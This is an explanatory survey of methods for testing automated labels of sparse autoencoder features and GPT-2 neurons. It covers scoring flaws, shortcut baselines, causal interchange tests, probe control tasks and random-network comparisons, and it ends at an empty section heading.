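Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring formulas give lower scores to labels that are too broad. They took labels known to fit their neurons and added random inputs until each label covered twice as many inputs. A usable score should then fall. Ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons and F1 for 99.8%, but balanced accuracy fell for only 54%, and correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs for 60%. The failures were concentrated among neurons that rarely fire, which is a problem for SAE features because they are trained to fire rarely. Oikarinen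 and colleagues think the top-and-random mixture also explains why a later audit found low F1 scores for some of OpenAI's best-scoring labels.

According to the credits of the 2023 paper, Leo Gao was the first on the team to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) still describes machine-written labels for SAE features as tending to be too broad.

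### What current pipelines do differently

A labelling model that is given only the texts with the strongest activations tends to write concise, specific labels, but these fit weaker activations less well. Sampling texts from the whole activation range improves average scores, although Paulo and colleagues found that it can also produce labels too broad to be meaningful. As a compromise, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range.

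The same pipeline makes the test harder. Two models from different companies each write labels and test the other's, using separate articles for writing and testing. Besides 50 random negatives, the scoring model sees up to 50 texts on which the feature does not fire but a feature with a similar direction does. For example, if a feature similar to the "stop" feature fires on "bus stop", the label "the word stop" would start to lose points.

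In other pipelines, a model proposes a label, looks for texts that should and should not make the feature fire, checks whether the feature fires on them, and revises the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues list both agents that run such tests and revision by counterexample as ways to make a label testable. OpenAI found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for counterexamples raised the labels' scores. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to put a feature's internal representation into words. When its reference labels are filtered, the judging model is warned against vague ones such as "things", "terms" or "important words".

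These changes have not made scores stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection, the examples drawn from it, the model that writes the labels, and the wording. Together these choices moved scores more than the design of the SAE did. The study also measured how consistently features kept their scores, where 1 is perfect consistency and values below 0.5 are poor. When only the draw of examples changed, consistency under detection was 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for another. Under fuzzing it was 0.35 and 0.16, and under simulation it was slightly below zero for both. A single score for a single feature is therefore weak evidence, though an average over thousands of features may still be useful. Labels for the same feature stayed similar even when their scores differed widely, so comparing their wording doesn't reveal the problem.

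The test items can also contain clues to the right answer. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their labels and scores. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in the activating texts and 3.6 in the non-activating texts. A rule that used only the number of marks, including how many the non-activating texts carry, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without the labels. The language models that had the labels reached 0.838.

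The counting rule's success doesn't show that the language models were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that the two groups had matching marks, the rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of the one Llama model Chen retested changed by only 0.001. Chen did not find that published rankings of features or SAEs were wrong. But the scores themselves are harder to interpret, since 0.84 is less impressive when a rule that ignores the label gets 0.97. In a related result, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines can score nearly as well as trained SAEs.

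### Features that miss what they seem to detect

The "stop" label is too broad for its feature, and a narrower label would fix this. For some features, no label would. A feature may activate on many texts about watermelons but not on others that look just the same, so any sensible description of the first group also covers the second.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fire on new text similar to their known examples, without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 passages on which it fires and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones with the same meaning or pattern. Feature sensitivity is the share of new passages on which the feature fires. It is close to label precision for an ideal label, one that covers everything like the examples and nothing else. In early experiments, they also gave GPT-4.1-mini a machine-written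 label, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 met their conditions. Most had high sensitivity, and 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test. But 82 of those 1,347, or 6%, fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

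The new passages may have failed to activate the feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 new passages that had failed, mixed with genuine activating passages and unrelated ones. The raters, who did not know which passages were which, called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones and only one of the 62 unrelated ones. So in most cases the feature had missed a passage that looked right to a person.

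The 6% applies only to features that passed the filter. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when their examples were cut short, which probably left the simpler ones. They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew larger. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A "maths" feature may not fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead. A feature with this flaw is dangerous for someone who wants to catch every harmful request, because its activating examples look perfect even though it misses some requests.

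### Where the pipeline fails

A researcher can't tell from a low score whether to retrain the SAE or rewrite the label. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases with a visual tool, and tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating passages and three labels, each written by a different language model. Each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

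Three interpretability experts used the tool independently for about two hours each. They judged some features by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgments sorted the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation: no coherent pattern in the passages | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed syntax: labels omit a shared word part or similar surface pattern | 0.4% | 7% | 5% |
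| Missed context: labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If these figures are roughly right, most failures come from the SAE, and better prompts for the labelling model would not help much. But the experts put only 88, 85 and 106 features into these categories by hand. Noisy activation made up 18% to 24% of those, but more than 40% after the classifier had finished. The two figures need not match, because the hand-judged features were not a random sample, but the jump shows how much the totals depend on the classifier.

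Kim and colleagues also checked the categories against 233 features that one of them had judged with help from a language model. The experts' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. The check was harder than average because the tool had steered the experts towards ambiguous features. Still, the estimate that about half of the labels are good is loose and covers only one SAE.

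When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed thresholds on automated scores, the thresholds put 58% of the noisy features in the well-explained category, so labels that experts would reject can evidently pass the usual tests.

An expert found one failure only by comparing two features. Feature 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates feature 13256 instead. Each label looked faithful on its own, but the comparison showed that the SAE had split one pattern at an arbitrary place. No score that tests features one at a time would have found this.

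### One label for many features

One label can also cover many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked at 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier project, using only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

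McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. The average information in a label is:

information = log₂ N − Σ (n ÷ N) × log₂ n

N is the number of features, n is the number that share a given label, and the sum runs over the different labels. A unique label supplies all 9.50 bits needed to identify one of the 722 features. The label "Plural nouns" narrows the choice to 101 features, which supplies 2.84 bits. The average over all features is 6.65 bits, or 70% of the bits needed. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

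Detection scores cannot reveal this. If two features fire on the same test texts and have the same label, they get the same score, and that score can be high. McCann suggests two remedies, the simpler of which is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then become 0.009. But adding a different meaningless word to each label would make the labels unique and restore the full score.

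The discrimination score is better. It compares each feature with the k other features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbour, one draws pairs of texts in which the first activates the feature but not the neighbour, and the second does the opposite. Given the label, a language model estimates how likely the feature is to fire on each text.

discrimination score = average over the k neighbours of the share of pairs in which the first text gets the higher estimate

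If the label is "the word stop" and a neighbour fires on "bus stop", the model has no basis for choosing "don't stop", so the score should be about 0.5. With the correct label, it should be close to 1. McCann defines this score but reports no results from using it.

The 82% figure may not hold for other sets of labels. Many of the most common labels in this set are about grammar, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", and experts who label many similar features will repeat themselves. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often, but this is untested, and the labels from Paulo and colleagues' pipeline are often whole sentences, which are less likely to match word for word.

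A good reply to the whole complaint is that a feature's layer and number already identify it, so its label only needs to describe it. Several layers may carry the information that a noun is plural, in which case the same label would be accurate for a feature in each. McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless in this way. The discrimination score also doesn't penalise two features that fire on exactly the same texts, because there are no pairs to draw.

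Sharing a label becomes a fault when it hides a difference that matters for the claim. The experts noted that some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra or in scientific writing, and that others predicted words such as "are" and "were". The three Llama features that share the label "references to coffee" are similar. The differences among the plural features matter little to a reader who only wants to know whether a model represents plurals. But a claim that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" to choose a verb could refer to any of 101 features, and a researcher who tests it by removing the wrong one may see no change.

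## Turning a label into a testable claim: an audit of GPT-2 neurons

Before testing a claim about "the plural nouns feature", a researcher has to say which inputs count as plural nouns and what the feature should do on them. In 2023, Huang and colleagues did this for GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. They turned each label into a claim about when its neuron fires, and groups of similar labels into claims about what the model uses those neurons for. GPT-2 XL and the labels are now old, and much of this research has moved from neurons to SAE features, but later tests still draw on theirs.

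### A label as a set of strings

A label such as "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to years, whereas a language model receives only text. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a label as standing for a set of strings, S. For this label, S contains "2000" and "2001", but also phrases such as "the year before 2002". The observational claim is then:

for every input q in the test set, a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S

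Here a(q) is the neuron's activation on q, or its highest activation if q has several tokens. "If and only if" means the neuron must fire on everything in S and nothing else. Label precision falls if the neuron doesn't fire on "2001", and label recall falls if it fires on "pizza".

S has no end, because there is always another way to refer to the same year, so a test can only use a sample from it. Even this simple label needed a decision about whether "between" includes 2000 and 2003 themselves. (Huang and colleagues decided that it does.)

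They collected two groups of sentences for each label. To find cases where the neuron fails to activate on text that fits the label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases and write a sentence around each. To find cases where it activates on text that doesn't fit, they searched a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each word fits the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most mistakes concerned spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. They therefore used a short program for labels about spelling. They left out incorrect and ambiguous sentences.

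In practice, then, the list of words GPT-3.5 generated for a label served as the label's definition. The list for "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking" includes "grateful", "vital" and "ignore", which clearly fit, but also "forgive", which is doubtful, and it contains "crucial" twice. Another model would have generated a somewhat different list, which would have changed the label's score.

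### Results for 300 labels

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues had written that such labels account, "according to GPT-4", for most of what strongly activates the neuron. In the new test, the labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50, and F1 of 0.56. On average, then, a neuron failed to activate on about a third of the sentences that fit its label, and about half of its activations in the test were on words that did not fit.

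Some of the firings used to measure recall come from sentences written to fit the label, and others from sentences chosen because the neuron fires on them. The recall of 0.50 is therefore not an estimate of how often the label would be right about a firing in ordinary text. The precision figure has a different weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a generated list of fitting texts always leaves some out, which favours labels that are too narrow. The search for other firings partly makes up for this, because such labels lose recall on them.

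The labels did contain information, because F1 was 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others.

Some labels were wrong because the neuron also fired on the opposite concept. One neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact on the economy" and "a drastic impact on the economy". The neuron's activations were similar for both, so it apparently responded to descriptions of a change's size, whether large or small. Among 100 labels whose neurons fired on words that did not fit, at least six had this problem. More often, the extra words were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own, as expected if neurons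 are polysemantic.

F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with the original simulation score, so among these labels a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label. But all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect, so the result does not mean that a label scoring 0.9 is no better than one scoring 0.2. Tian and colleagues later compared scores across a wider range, for 2,061 SAE features, and found a still weak correlation of 0.24 between a feature's automated interpretability score and how reliably it fires on texts like its examples.

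Huang and colleagues also asked whether several neurons with similar labels would do better together than individually. They trained a linear probe on the neurons' activations to predict whether a text fits the label, and compared it with a probe trained on random neurons from the same layer.

| Neurons used | F1, neurons chosen by label | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
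| 1, with a probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2, with a probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4, with a probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with a probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Choosing 16 neurons by their labels worked only slightly better than choosing 16 at random. Someone who reported only the 0.73 might take it as support for the labels.

### How a high score can hide a false label

Suppose a neuron labeled "the years 2000 and 2001" fires on "2000" but not on "2001". Half of the label is wrong. The simulation score used ten texts, five top-activating and five random. The top-activating texts contain "2000", so the label fits them. As with the label "the word stop", the mistake can show up only if a text contains a counterexample, here "2001".

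Let n be the share of texts in the collection that contain "2001". A random text lacks it with probability 1 − n, and all five lack it with probability (1 − n)⁵. Therefore:

chance of meeting a counterexample = 1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

The approximation holds when n is small. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", a test has about a 0.5% chance of including such a text, and in the other 99.5% of tests a simulator that follows the label can get a perfect score. A researcher would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. Sampling only sentences that fit the label requires far fewer. Of 20 such sentences, about ten should contain "2001", and the neuron will not activate on any of those.

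The formula slightly overstates the problem because it leaves out the top-activating texts. A passage about the year 2000 may well mention 2001 too. But most rare counterexamples have no such connection to the top texts.

### From firing to causing

A neuron can fire on every year without the model ever using it to answer a question about years. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a second, causal claim, that the neuron carries the concept from the input to the output. This requires a task whose answer depends on the concept and which the model always gets right. Their illustration is the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model should complete with Y + 1. The test has three steps:

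1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now answers 2001, as it did for the source, instead of 2024.

This is an interchange intervention. The causal claim is that the answer changes in this way for every pair of prompts, and the score is the share of pairs for which it does:

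interchange intervention accuracy = (pairs for which the model gives the source's answer) ÷ (all pairs)

The experiment used six broad concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. About 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total, fall under these. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and each task had 256 pairs of prompts.

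They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so they swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer up to all of it. They chose each group by the neurons' labels and scores, at random, or by correlation. The correlation method picks neurons that are highly active on the concept's words in the test prompts and less active on the other words.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones, and far worse than those chosen by correlation. Labels about numbers were the exception, doing better than random but still much worse than correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation (about 1,280 of 6,400) accounted for 80% of the effect, so even choosing by correlation did not narrow the concept down to a small group of neurons.

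The correlation method isn't a fair competitor for the labels, because it used the test prompts themselves. But it shows that some neurons mattered much more than others, and the labels mostly didn't identify them, which is a serious failure for someone deciding which neurons to edit.

It is less clear that the labels were false. The label "years" would perfectly describe a neuron that has an activation of 1 on every year and 0 on everything else. But copying its activation from a prompt about 2000 into a prompt about 2023 would replace 1 with 1, so the answer would stay 2024 and the neuron would fail the test. To pass, the neuron must carry information about which year the prompt mentions, and the label doesn't imply that it does. The definition allows prompts with other words in place of the year, such as "college", which could test a simple year detector. In the experiment, however, Huang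 and colleagues filled the prompts with strings that fit the concept.

The choice of tasks also limits what we can conclude from a failure. Huang and colleagues note that one neuron might detect numbers while another compares them, even if both are labeled "numerical values". They treat success on even one task as strong evidence for a label, and each failure as a reason to trust it less. With only two tasks for each concept, a neuron could easily have a role that neither task requires.

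### What later causal tests changed

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses interchange intervention accuracy for most of its tasks of this kind. It avoids the ambiguity about years by having researchers name the exact variable that a component should represent. In an arithmetic task, for example, the variable might be whether a 1 is carried to the tens column. Adding 17 and 25 involves a carry, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If a component represents the carry, copying its activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark Huang helped create, also tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a city, such as its country, from others, such as its language.

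Huang and colleagues suspected that single neurons were the wrong unit to study. The *MIB* results support that suspicion, but not replacing neurons with SAE features. In one task, the variable was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For Gemma 2, directions trained to carry this variable had an average accuracy of 76%, compared with 63% for a selection of ordinary dimensions of the model's activations and 54% for a selection of SAE features.

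A label written from a component's inputs may also miss its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared such labels with labels written from the words that a feature makes more likely. One of their features is active mainly on competitive business and financial text, but turning it up promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The labels written from inputs better described what activates a feature, while those written from outputs were generally more useful for identifying which of three sets of generated texts came from steering it. Combining both kinds usually worked best.

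Single SAE features have done better than GPT-2's neurons, though on an easier test. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), each feature's concept was the next token most over-represented when the feature fired. Removing the feature harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The share ranged from 24% to 58% across four layers of two small Pythia models. This test counts small changes in the model's prediction error, whereas Huang and colleagues required the model's answer to change. The two results are therefore compatible, and more than half of the features in the newer study still lack support.

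A feature that closely matches a concept doesn't necessarily have a large effect either. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten features that respond to particular names. The more selective features tended to have smaller effects when removed (a correlation of −0.56), but ten features are too few to establish a trend.

### What "related to" denotes

More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", which leaves open how close the relation has to be. Similarly, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover toppings, all Italian food, or both. Other labels name a broad concept and then a narrower one. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks.

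The choice can decide whether a label passes. Suppose a neuron fires on every full stop and nothing else. If the label means only full stops, its precision is 100%. If it means all sentence-ending punctuation, its precision is 33% on a test with equal numbers of full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but 90% on texts where 90% of sentences end in a full stop. In conversation, people usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by asking the speaker what they meant, but someone reading a label in a database has no one to ask.

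Even when a label is clearly worded, it may be unclear which languages it covers. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied features of Gemma 3 27B with labels such as "political leaders" and "Olympic athletes". Each feature had fired on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of English rewordings, 25.6% of Serbian translations in Latin letters, and 34.6% of the same translations in Cyrillic. The labels are therefore fairly accurate if S contains only English, but much less accurate if it contains every language. Karne checked only the last token of each sentence, so in some of the misses the feature may have fired earlier in the sentence.

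Huang and colleagues suggested writing labels in something stricter than ordinary language, such as a programming language. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) took up the idea in *Semantic Regexes*, with a small formal language for labels. It distinguishes the exact string "color", variants such as "colors" and "coloring", and the field of colours, such as "red" and "blue". The phrase "related to color" could mean any of the three. The formal labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. Some vagueness remains, because someone still has to decide whether "rusty" belongs to the field of colours.

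### The zero threshold and "all and only"

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint positive activation, which may mean very little, counted as much as a strong one. Zero isn't a natural cut-off in GPT-2, because its neurons can produce small negative values as well as positive ones. The threshold probably wasn't the main cause of the low scores, though. A probe on a single neuron can learn its own cut-off, and it raised average F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60.

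Zero is often a more meaningful cutoff for SAE features. The features that Karne tested stay at exactly zero until their input passes a threshold learned in training. *SAGE* (2025) uses a stricter cutoff and counts a feature as firing only above half of the highest activation among its initial examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead test whether the average activation is higher on five sentences that fit the label than on five that do not.

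These rules can disagree. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on one of the five fitting sentences, 0 on the other four, and 1 on all five unrelated sentences. The averages are 2 and 1, so the label passes the comparison of averages. With a threshold of zero, however, the label's precision is only 20% and its recall is 17%. Raising the threshold to 5 leaves precision at 20% but increases recall to 100%.

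Taken literally, "all and only" is too strict for almost any label, because one exception would refute it. Huang and colleagues more reasonably use it to define errors and then report how many there are. F1 may still penalize a label too heavily when the neuron responds to several concepts. If the label correctly names one of them, every firing on the others lowers its recall, even though the label would be accurate if it began with "among other things".

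What a label is used for determines whether it matters more that the component fires on every instance of the concept or that it fires only on those instances. Someone who wants to catch every harmful request needs the component to fire on all of them, and may accept some false alarms. The component has to fire only when the concept is present if someone treats a firing as proof of the concept.

Checking for both false positives and misses can also lead to a better label. Huang and colleagues found that the neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The days it missed had no "on" before them. Either kind of error alone might have looked like noise, but together they suggest that the neuron responds partly to the preposition.

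## Comparing a label's score with chance

A score means little without a baseline, the score that an uninformative component, label or model gets on the same test. For example, sixteen GPT-2 neurons chosen by their labels seemed to detect concepts well, but Huang and colleagues found that sixteen random neurons did nearly as well.

The simplest baseline is guessing, which scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy or AUROC. It is often too easy to beat, because even a useless component takes in ordinary text, and text is full of patterns. Researchers therefore use three harder baselines:

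- Random labels: they train the same probe on labels assigned at random, to see how much it can learn by memorising.
- Random features: they build a dictionary from random directions in the trained model, to see how much of the score depends on having learned the directions.
- A random model: they run the whole analysis on a model of the same design whose weights are random numbers, to see how much of the score comes from the text and the design.

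### Random labels for a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then calculated:

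selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network could have scored nearly as well just by memorizing. Selectivity and accuracy also rank ELMo's first two layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

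Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accepted the need for controls but objected to using random tags. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag every time, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag, which is not how real tagging works. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model scored 74% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the study suggested the opposite. Success on random tags may therefore not come from the probe alone.

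A probe that guessed parts of speech from word frequency would do well on the real tags and badly on the random ones, so it would be selective without detecting part of speech itself. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat high selectivity as a sign that the model's activations encode the property.

A better control tests for the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly without that reasoning. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for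 one model and 0.26 for the other.

### Random features in a trained model

A reasonable way to check an SAE is to give it data whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 directions drawn from a list of 3,200. Some directions appeared often and most appeared rarely. They trained four kinds of SAE on the result, each with 3,200 features, and measured:

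explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other designs recovered 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, though how weak depends on the design.

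Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that they prevented from learning fully. They used Gemma 2 2B and gave each SAE about 74,000 features. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine what makes each feature fire. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

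Language models labelled a sample of 200 features from each SAE and scored the labels by detection. Labels for the partly random SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. The partly random SAEs also scored close to the fully trained ones at finding a single feature that predicts a given concept (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing facts such as which country a city is in (0.73 against 0.72).

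The closest matches come mainly from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder could also learn freely. The stricter versions did worse on several tests. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had labels scoring above 0.7, and with fixed directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6.

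The experiment shows that an SAE can get close to the maximum score without fully learning its directions, so a reader cannot tell from a score of 0.87 alone whether an SAE has fully learned them. The experiment does not show that random features are as good as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

### A model with random weights

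Randomising the language model is more drastic, because a model with random weights has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

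The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but random versions scored somewhat lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word when it enters the model). The same word was then represented by different numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

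The noise result suggests why random models do so well. One feature from an untrained model fires on the word "papers", and its label correctly mentions that word. A random model still gives "papers" the same embedding each time, and its layers need not destroy that regularity. Suppose an input h is a sum of a few directions, the columns of a matrix D, in amounts z, plus some noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives:

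h = D z + noise

W h = (W D) z + W × noise

The multiplication changes the directions from D to W D but leaves the amounts z the same. An SAE may therefore find the same patterns before and after it. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps can preserve this structure too, and may even strengthen it.

Labels for features of random, untrained models can still be meaningful. "The word papers" can be a true label for such a feature, and it could pass a well-designed test of what makes the feature fire. But the label is not evidence that the model learned anything about papers in training, or that it uses the feature to predict text, since an untrained model predicts text very badly. The random model is therefore a baseline for claims about what a model has learned, but not for every claim about what a component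 responds to.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the two kinds of model. Let p be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on a given token, and add up over all tokens:

token entropy = − Σ p × log₂ p

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has 2 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, while features of random models mostly still fired on only one or a few tokens. Only trained models had features that both fired on many different tokens and had labels that predicted their firing well. The wording of the labels could hide this difference. In one random model, a feature's label began "Adjectives describing size", although its strongest examples all contained "small".

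### Scoring without the label

Another baseline removes only the label. Chen, whose counting rule beat language models at fuzzing, proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a label. First, the score must be higher than that of every rule in a list, fixed in advance, of rules that ignore both the label and the text. Second, the score must fall to the level of those rules or below when the scoring model is given another feature's label.

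Simulation scores on Neuronpedia's stored test passages fail the first condition. The passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of those that activate a feature, the activation is strongest on the ninth token. A rule that always predicts an activation on that token has a correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. A commercial model called Jev, which was given the labels, reached 0.48.

Chen then cut new passages of 64 tokens at random places, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. This left no equivalent of the ninth-token trick, and a rule that picked the middle token scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with labels from other features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.19 and 0.02, respectively. The score of 0.33 is much better evidence for the labels than the earlier 0.48, because the difference between 0.33 and 0.01 is hard to explain by anything other than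 the labels.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they reported spots in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without allowing for how many would pass by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. Their argument starts from the fact that researchers infer an explanation of a model from a limited number of runs, just as a pollster infers public opinion from a sample. An explanation is therefore an estimate, so it needs a statement of its uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives. The most basic alternative is that the same method would have produced an equally good explanation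 from a random network. To test it, researchers repeat the analysis on many random networks and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual limit of 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

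Méloux and colleagues applied this to BERT, an older language model, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none beat probes on 100 random versions of BERT by a statistically significant margin. Their advantage over the random versions grew in later layers. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only in the middle layers.

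A critic could call this test too harsh, because a random BERT still carries information about which words are present, and words such as "terrible" reveal a lot about a review. Méloux and colleagues accept the point for parts of speech. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but the experiment found no clear sign that training had added any. They also suggest other comparisons, such as shuffled labels and partly trained models, and ask researchers to report which one they used.

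An explanation can also beat a random network without being the right one. Méloux and colleagues imagine a model in which two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If either unit is removed, the other still gives every correct answer. "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" therefore both fit perfectly, and comparing them with chance doesn't show which is right. More interventions can distinguish them. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which would not happen if B alone produced it.

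They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. A machine-written label could reasonably qualify until someone cites it as evidence.

### Finding a "deception feature" by luck

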